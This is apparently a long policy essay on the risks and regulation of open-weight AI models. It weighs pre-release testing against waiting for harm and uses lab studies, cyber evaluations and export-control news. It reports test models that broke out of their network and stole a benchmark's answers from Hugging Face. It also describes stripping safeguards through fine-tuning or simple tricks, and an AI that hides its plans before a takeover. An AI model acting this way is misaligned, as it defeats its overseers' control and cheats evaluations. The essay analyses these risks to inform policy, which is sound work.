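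A developer can also keep publishing but attach stricter conditions. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use and modification, whereas Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3. Meta's own licence for Llama 4, in 2025, gave no rights to companies based in the European Union. A bank in Paris could still easily copy the model, but could not lawfully build on it. Such terms restrict law-abiding companies but do little to stop criminals, who ignore licences. According to SlashData, as quoted by Mozilla, 31% of buyers prioritise licensing terms.

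Meta has changed direction on open weights more than once. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that one of Meta's models "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". *Open Weight Durability* suggests that Meta favours open weights when it is behind and loses interest when it thinks it is ahead. Muse Glimmer followed in August. According to gen-ai.news' *Welcome Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta published the weights of a larger model on 14 October, which it presents as close to the frontier. This release is consistent with that suggestion, since Meta was still trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time.

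Several countries would be worse off if such releases ended. Consensus Drift counts six national AI projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, that are built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral. It calls Mistral the closest thing to a frontier open-weight developer outside the United States and China. These projects avoid the cost of training a base model, but they depend on other developers to keep releasing new ones.

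An old copy of a model loses value faster in some uses than in others. A model that sorts invoices well this year will sort them just as well next year, but a bank defending itself against hackers needs a model close to the best available. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. If every developer stopped publishing weights and closed models kept improving at the same pace, the best open model would be 16 to 19 months behind after a year.

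### China's policy on publishing weights

*Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, by the European think tank CFG, warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. This is exaggerated for models already downloaded, which Beijing cannot take back. But the warning is fair for future models, since most of the capable open-weight models Hedlin lists are Chinese.

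In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for security and control in the same speech. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance these with openness. It could stop the releases, but it evidently did not consider K3 too dangerous to publish. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the government to stop the releases, since the authorities already watch domestic networks closely. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason.

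According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported nine days before the speech that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release.

On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology. It exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, as well as technology that developers have already made public. Open-source exports would get a simpler licensing process. The ministry said most AI technologies could still be exported freely. It accepted comments on the draft until 15 November.

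CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* introduces the draft as a sign that China's long support for open models may be shifting. The first evidence afterwards pointed more towards supervision than closure. Companies had to register certain transfers immediately, and on 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, as ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also available for download that week. Leonhard Xu, a consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), noted that export control does not usually mean an export ban.

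Beijing also has diplomatic reasons to continue. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* cites promises in Chinese policy documents to help developing countries build their AI capabilities, and an academic article that presents powerful open models as a "digital public good".

The greater risk may be that future models become capable enough to fall under China's proposed export controls. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. General-purpose models are getting better at both, so a successor to K3 could be covered even if Moonshot never designed it for hacking. Foreign customers might still be able to use it through Moonshot's API, but Moonshot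 could then raise the price or cut them off.

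## The case for testing the most capable models before release

China's draft export controls single out technology for writing malicious code and finding software flaws. Many American and British safety researchers worry about the same abilities, and about models that could help someone make a biological weapon. They argue that a developer should find out how much a model would help an attacker before publishing its weights, because afterwards it is too late to withhold them. Amodei holds this view and also regards dependence on closed models as a real drawback. In the statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition.

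### Amodei's position

Amodei's greater fear is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. This fear does not depend on whether weights are public, because the most dangerous model, he writes, may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open models from any country may be riskier in these ways than closed ones.

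He proposes three measures:

| Measure | Fear it addresses | Amodei's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling | Mainly authoritarian power, and indirectly misuse | China makes few such chips, so without American ones it cannot train stronger models than the US |
| Crack down on industrial-scale distillation | Authoritarian power | Distillation lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would normally allow |
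| Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed | Misuse and alignment problems | Testers can check directly for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release |

Amodei welcomes proposals to fully exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He also says that testing should determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk.

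Techdirt (2026), a technology blog that opposes restrictions on open models, objects that tests would catch dangerous abilities however a developer had obtained them, so a crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and would only hurt cheaper competitors. The objection holds for misuse, but Amodei is also concerned about China's army, which would not submit a secret model for testing and could use distillation to improve it. The crackdown would also protect Anthropic's sales, whatever Amodei's motive.

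Amodei does not want the government to bar American businesses from using Chinese models, because the users he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. If the government banned K3, an insurer in Ohio would stop using it, but a criminal gang that had downloaded the weights would keep using it. Amodei says that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and that this has never been his goal.

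His position therefore differs from that of the Trump administration officials who wanted to restrict models by country of origin. The sanctions they considered against Chinese labs accused of distillation might deter theft, but they would be a poor way to prevent misuse. A rule based on nationality would apply even to a harmless Chinese translation model, and it wouldn't cover dangerous American models.

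A stricter view is that nobody should publish the weights of frontier models. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has long argued against releasing the weights of the largest models. Hedlin notes that some AI safety experts predict a ban "before too long", though they may not want one. Hedlin thinks an American prohibition would be a big mistake, because Chinese models would keep spreading elsewhere and the United States would lose its chance to make open models safer.

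### What open release changes

Closed models can also be dangerous, so the case for special caution with open-weight models depends on what a developer gives up by publishing weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the main differences between open-weight and closed models.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

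Users can also remove the refusals the developer trained into the weights. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an expert review backed by many governments, others could undo these protections by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites tests in which the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training.

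Nobody can monitor every copy of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model may notice that a customer keeps asking about attacks on power stations, and close the account. If the same person runs an open model at home, no one else sees the requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do any of this, so the concern is a small number of determined people.

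Finally, fixes reach only the people who install them. Critics make this point, and so does Z.ai, the developer of the open model GLM-5.2. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to many products, and that nothing guarantees the companies behind those products will adopt the fix. An attacker has no reason to install a version that refuses more requests.

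A developer may do better to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. Casper and colleagues describe one project that did this with less than 1% of the computing needed for training and greatly reduced the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The project also discarded many harmless documents. OpenAI tried a milder version with gpt-oss, roughly halving some of the biology data, and saw little effect. The method seems less promising for cybersecurity, because repairing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular" training, which he thinks may make open models safer.

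Safeguards on closed models leak too, so open release does not replace perfect control with none.

### How small risks add up

The usual way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the risk that open release adds to the risk from existing alternatives, such as closed models and other technologies. For example, if a new model explains a dangerous laboratory step but textbooks and earlier open models explain it just as well, the new model adds little risk.

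This keeps regulators from attributing existing dangers to a model. But it has a weakness that the same review calls the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose existing tools create a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and a regulator approves any model that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. If each model raises it by the full tenth, the risk is 1.1% after the first release and 1.21% after the second. After eight releases it is 2.14%, more than double the original risk, even though every model passed.

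The regulator could instead compare every model with the original 1% and allow the risk to rise by at most a quarter, to 1.25%. It would then reject the third model, which would take the risk to 1.33%. But if a developer abroad published that model anyway, the risk would still rise, and rejecting an equally capable fourth model would prevent very little. A regulator therefore needs to track both total and marginal risk, and to account for releases it does not control.

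A new open model may be no more capable than the best closed models and still greatly expand what people can do without supervision. Testers will underestimate this effect if they compare the open model with closed models whose safeguards they have switched off.

### Evidence from biology

The largest trial in a real laboratory found that AI helped beginners little. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

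Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain the difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (well over a doubling). People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial provides little evidence about those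 obstacles.

AI helped far more in a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had backgrounds outside science and engineering and worked through many problems, some with AI and some without. The other 47 could program, and most did a single task. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores available.

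The two results are compatible because a model can tell a beginner what to do but cannot easily teach steady hands or how to recognize a healthy cell culture. The study by Zhang and colleagues had few participants. They knew whether they were using AI, and some found questions from two of the tests online. But even after a large correction for these problems, the effect on written work would probably still be substantial.

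Neither study measured the risk of open release directly, because both mainly tested closed models. Hong and colleagues came close by using models without safety classifiers, which gave participants roughly as much help as an equally capable open model would. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This weakens the claim that keeping a model closed keeps such information from beginners, at least with the safeguards of 2025.

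Models have also improved since these studies. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison. CAISI did not check whether these answers were accurate. Still, people can now download a model that is probably better than most of the models in the laboratory trial, and nobody has published a similar trial of it.

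OpenAI studied the added risk of an open release before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars. They removed the model's refusals, trained it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the result with other models.

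The altered gpt-oss still did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its threshold for high risk. On outside biology tests, the altered model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open model with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available, and OpenAI released it. The researchers probably overestimated its lead over rival open models because they had not given those models the same hostile training.

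This is the closest example to the test Amodei wants, and it shows that a developer can examine both the model it plans to publish and the version an attacker could make. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the threshold and decided whether its own model had passed. A developer repeating the test in 2026 could compare its model with GLM-5.2 instead of R1, and a much more dangerous model would then seem to add little risk.

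### Evidence from cybersecurity

Government testers have looked more closely at open models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested K3 before Moonshot released its weights. CAISI reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of turning 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2, the best open model until then, scored 24%. K3 never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

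The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

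K3 therefore extended the capabilities that anyone could download, but it did not match closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would probably be a harder target. The results are preliminary, and the score for turning flaws into attacks comes from a single set of tests.

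Attackers also care about price. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of one long attempt to attack a simulated network, using the developers' advertised prices. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could make about 12 attempts with Opus or 840 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far in each attempt, but a cheap, weaker model can still be useful to someone who wants to attack hundreds of badly protected targets.

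### Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

These tests measure how a model could help an attacker. The industry letter mainly replies that defenders need comparable models too, and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws, as with open-source software.

Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He writes that defending against that virus would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

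Techdirt compares this to the old argument that publishing software code helps hackers, and says that in practice openness has led to faster fixes. It finds that Amodei's statement offers little evidence that AI is different. The record of open-source software supports the letter on cybersecurity, because a company can write a fix and send it to millions of machines within days. That record is much less informative about biology. A better model might help scientists design a vaccine, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

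The laboratory trial showed that attackers also face slow physical work, so Amodei may be overestimating how quickly someone could make a weapon. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach much of the population. The difference in consequences is a good reason for caution, even though the evidence about beginners is mixed. Amodei says that tests should answer the question.

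Even in cybersecurity, defenders have the harder job in some respects. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, which also does security testing, points out in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that attackers need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to cover everything. UK AISI suggests that defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare in the months before open models catch up. That works only if the defenders who need access have it, and a small hospital is less likely to have it than a large bank.

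### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of defenders lacking suitable tools. OpenAI (2026) says the models responsible were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks, so it had reduced their refusals and turned off the filters it applies to customers' requests. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's network and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took them from its database.

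Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI came forward, reports that the company's own AI monitoring helped it notice the intrusion. Staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. After closed models refused the work, the staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

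Willison called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders. According to The Next Web, it became the founding story of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in late July with 37 members. Mishcon de Reya argues more broadly that a supplier's safeguards restrict only people who follow the rules. The firm adds that closed weights did not prevent the attack, which came from a leading lab's own models.

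This supports having a capable open model ready for emergencies, as Hugging Face now recommends. It is weaker support for the letter's claim that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. GLM-5.2 was well behind GPT-5.6 Sol in cyber ability, but it was good enough to analyse the records. Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work and keep the data private more than it needed the most powerful one.

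The attack also illustrates Amodei's concern. It showed what very capable models can do without their usual safeguards, and anyone who downloaded an equally capable open model could remove its safeguards too. OpenAI switched off the prototype, which it could not have done if the model's weights had already been public.

A middle course would be to give trusted defenders less restricted access to closed models. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme, but only after the attack. Mishcon de Reya prefers this kind of tiered access, with real accountability, to a choice between unrestricted open models and closed ones that refuse professional work. Companies would need to apply before an emergency, and those the supplier turned down would still depend on open models. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

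The break-in is also a problem for supporters of testing, because it happened during a test of dangerous abilities, which is what Amodei wants to require. A law that made many more developers run such tests would also have to make them contain the models properly.

### Whether a testing duty would work as a ban

Critics suspect that mandatory testing would remove open models from the market without a ban. Techdirt warns that required tests can turn into expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can manage. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Sacks and others call this regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting big companies from competition.

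Supporters answer that small developers would be exempt from the tests. Forward Future, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, accepts that on Amodei's terms the duty would not affect most of its readers. Mishcon de Reya calls an exemption based on capability the right structure, but says that AI labs should not set the threshold alone. The exemption helps a university with a modest model much more than a startup trying to reach the frontier. If the startup had to repeat OpenAI's worst-case study, it might have to spend seven figures on computing for the test alone. That would add little to the cost of training a model like K3, but it would be a serious expense for a company that was only adapting one.

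The more difficult objection is that open models may face a stricter pass mark than closed ones. The Singapore Consensus recommends judging an open model by the harm it could do after users retrain it for malicious purposes. Tse and colleagues likewise want stricter limits for open models, because the developer cannot step in after release. A closed model could therefore pass because of its filters, while an equally capable open model failed because users can remove them. Above a certain level of capability, open models might all fail until developers found safeguards that users could not remove.

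Amodei can reply that if every open frontier model failed the test, this would be a finding about those models and not a rule against openness. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows that an open model can pass a worst-case test, although OpenAI judged the results itself. Better ways of removing dangerous knowledge could also let more capable models pass. But if such methods do not arrive, the critics are right that the test would in practice ban open frontier models. Supporters of testing would do better to admit this and defend the ban for models that could help kill large numbers of people. Less dangerous open models would remain available, so customers would lose the independence that open weights give them only when they needed the most capable models.

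Models from abroad complicate the case for testing. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) argued shortly before Amodei's statement that a government check before release would bind law-abiding American companies while open models spread beyond its reach. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that China's government would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because they threaten China too. The Singapore Consensus also describes the risks of open models as an area of mutual interest between countries, and Z.ai's work with Concordia suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer takes those risks seriously. But a voluntary framework falls far short of a requirement that the Chinese government would enforce.

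Without China's agreement, the United States could apply the testing requirement only to American developers and to models that Americans use. If Moonshot then refused to have K3's successor tested, American businesses would be barred from using it, while criminals could still download it. Amodei objects to the same outcome in a ban on Chinese models.

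## The case for waiting until harm appears

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes the dangers of open models seriously but would not restrict the models yet. In "Open Questions On Open Weights" (August 2026), he describes himself as neutral about open weights and predicts that they will not last. He thinks people who worry about AI should let events prove that prediction instead of campaigning for an early ban.

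### Alexander's argument

Alexander estimates that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first in closed models, which their developers can still withdraw. He reasons that if the leading companies learn to control their own AI, it would have six months to warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare.

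He worries more about people misusing open models, but he expects the damage to start small. Hackers already attack hundreds of people every day, so AI would at first add to a familiar problem. In biology, he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. His example of the early stage is an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one.

Alexander takes the September 11 attacks, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in as signs that governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly, sometimes too strongly, after they happen. He therefore argues that campaigners should demand early action only against dangers that would give no usable warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its plans until it was ready to act. He expects hacking with open models to give enough warning, causing billions of dollars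 of damage and some lawsuits, and then a ban, long before the internet stops working.

Alexander also expects safety advocates to lose an early campaign, along with all their political goodwill, because the supporters of open weights are powerful and sure of their cause. He would have the advocates publish an honest prediction and save their influence for dangers that nobody else will address. They could still back good policies that happen to hurt open models, as long as they admitted the side effect.

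He also agrees with the supporters about the value of owning an AI. Without open weights, he thinks users would have fewer ways to stay independent of the AI companies, and those ways would be harder. If defenders prevent even a small disaster, users will get to keep something valuable. He would be shocked if they managed it, but he thinks little would be lost by letting them try.

### How far open models trail closed ones

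In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones by matching them with earlier closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. The easiest need only a technical background, while the hardest would normally take an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

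In UK AISI's earlier tests, open models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind, so the gap seemed to be closing. The institute considers the results from simulated networks less certain because it had only a few of them. It also didn't tune the open models to perform at their best. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

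A newer measurement suggests the gap may be wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scores about as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. But Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests, so the gap may not have grown.

The gap in general ability is somewhat smaller. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months on its overall index since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the gap at four to eight months and concluded that it had narrowed over two years.

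In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score to when the open model's weights came out. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. In late 2026 it was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model.

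| Measurement | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier average | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | General | 64 days |

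These figures show no clear trend. The gap also changes from week to week because it grows until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

A model that nearly matches its rivals in general ability can trail them much further in a dangerous field. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, more than twice K3's score, on the British and American governments' test of turning known flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would include few examples of hacking for a model to learn from.

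There is less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and cyber tasks.

Alexander's six months is therefore a fair estimate for cyber and a slightly generous one for general ability.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

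Defenders put that much warning to use in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

By mid-September, anyone could download GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, five Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that this model too is strong at building complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

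Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others also found a large increase in GLM-5.3's ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had the model analyze security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

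Defenders therefore had about five months' warning from the closed model, close to Alexander's estimate, and those with access to Mythos used the time well. The US government imposed no rule on open releases in that time, and an American rule probably would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing.

### Whether smaller harms lead governments to act

Alexander expected hacking to get the government's attention, and the autumn of 2026 was an early test of that prediction. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a month of serious vulnerability disclosures that people online called "Black October". The month ended with a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month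 and there was little public sign of new harm.

By the end of October he was less comfortable with the word "fine". He expects companies to make an expensive change in how they work with software, but he thinks people can manage it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for example, a hacker would have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

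So far this fits Alexander's expectation that misuse would begin with harms society can absorb. The government's reaction does not yet fit his expectation, since the United States still had no rule limiting open releases in early December. The damage may not have been bad enough, or officials may have been unable to connect it to open models, because nobody else sees what a hacker does with a private copy.

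Open image models are a longer test of the same claim. The talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes widespread use of such models to make sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse images, has found that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline, where nobody is likely to detect the images. Many governments have outlawed the images, but people can still download the models. The harm is severe, but it is spread over many victims and years, with no single event that forces governments to act.

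Governments can move fast after a single shocking event. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded American surveillance powers, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The anthrax letters that followed killed five people, and a law tightening control over dangerous germs took effect about nine months after the first letters. That history partly supports Alexander, although Congress regulated the germs and didn't ban research on them. Rules take longer without such an event. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

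The US government also acted without waiting for harm when it ordered the suspension of Fable 5 over a weakness that nobody was known to have used in an attack. Alexander's account of politics therefore seems too simple. However, a similar order could not have withdrawn an open model.

### What a late ban would leave in circulation

The main difficulty with waiting is that a ban after the first disaster cannot recall the weights that people already have. Suppose the United States and China had jointly banned all new open releases on 5 December 2026, and every developer had obeyed. Anyone who had downloaded these models could have kept using them:

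| Model | Weights public | Closed model it roughly matches |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | By mid-September 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026, in building complete attacks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026, in general ability |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026, in general ability |

The comparison for GLM-5.3 comes from Anthropic, and the other two come from Raschka. Amazon released Ergo only four days before the imagined ban, but copies could have reached many countries by then. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that copies of an open model spread quickly.

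A ban would still have some effect. Websites could remove the files, and hosting companies could stop offering the models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A model as large as K3.1 Pro needs expensive machines, so a government could watch the companies that rent them out. These measures would do little to stop a criminal group with its own server and a copy of the weights.

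The longer a government takes to respond, the more capable the models that stay in circulation. As a rough rule, the open models left after a ban are as capable as the best closed models were a few months before it, because open models lag behind closed ones. If the first serious harm happened on 1 December 2026 and the lag was still four months, an immediate ban would leave open models about as capable as the best closed models of 1 August 2026. Each month of delay would move that date a month later.

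| Time from harm to ban | Date of the ban | Open models left in circulation match closed models from |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days, as with the Patriot Act | Mid-January 2027 | Mid-September 2026 |
| Nine months, as after the anthrax letters | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| Just over three years, as with the EU's AI Act | March 2030 | November 2029 |

Only the fastest response would keep open models near the capability level that caused the harm. Under either slower response, developers would keep publishing stronger models while lawmakers debated. For waiting to work, the first harm would also have to involve roughly the most dangerous ability available. If a robbery of a cryptocurrency exchange prompted the ban, open models might already be able to help with something much worse.

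Developers may act before governments do. Moonshot reported that it measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This is a hopeful sign, since no law required the Chinese company to do it. But a hacker can still use GLM-5.3 instead.

### Why hacking and biology differ

Alexander's case for waiting is strongest for hacking. Attacks happen constantly, so people would soon notice if open models made them much worse. Victims can usually restore their systems, and defenders learn from each attack. Old models also become less useful to hackers as companies fix the flaws those models can find. Lee's attacks on Firefox, for example, worked only until users received the updates. GLM-5.3 will probably be much less useful for attacking well-maintained software in 2030 than it was in 2026, although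 many organisations never update their systems.

Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that safety improvements in new models do nothing about old ones, whose biological abilities could be as deadly in 2035 as they are now. The human body can't be updated the way software can. Better vaccines and monitoring might reduce the danger, but they would take years and protect only the people they reached. Mcmurchie concludes that punishing people after the event is not enough.

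Alexander accepts that bioterrorism is scarier, but he takes comfort from the incompetence of most bioterrorists. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by people not working for a state, the median number of deaths is zero. He adds that anthrax, ricin and botulinum don't scale well. The strongest counterargument to his view, he says, is that the first AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt one between the time AI doubles attackers' effectiveness and the time it multiplies it a thousandfold.

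Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubles the effectiveness of biological attacks every four months, and that someone attempts an attack once every five years on average. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective would take about nine doublings, or three years. The chance of at least one attempt in that time would be about 45%, so the world would be more likely than not to reach the most dangerous stage without any warning.

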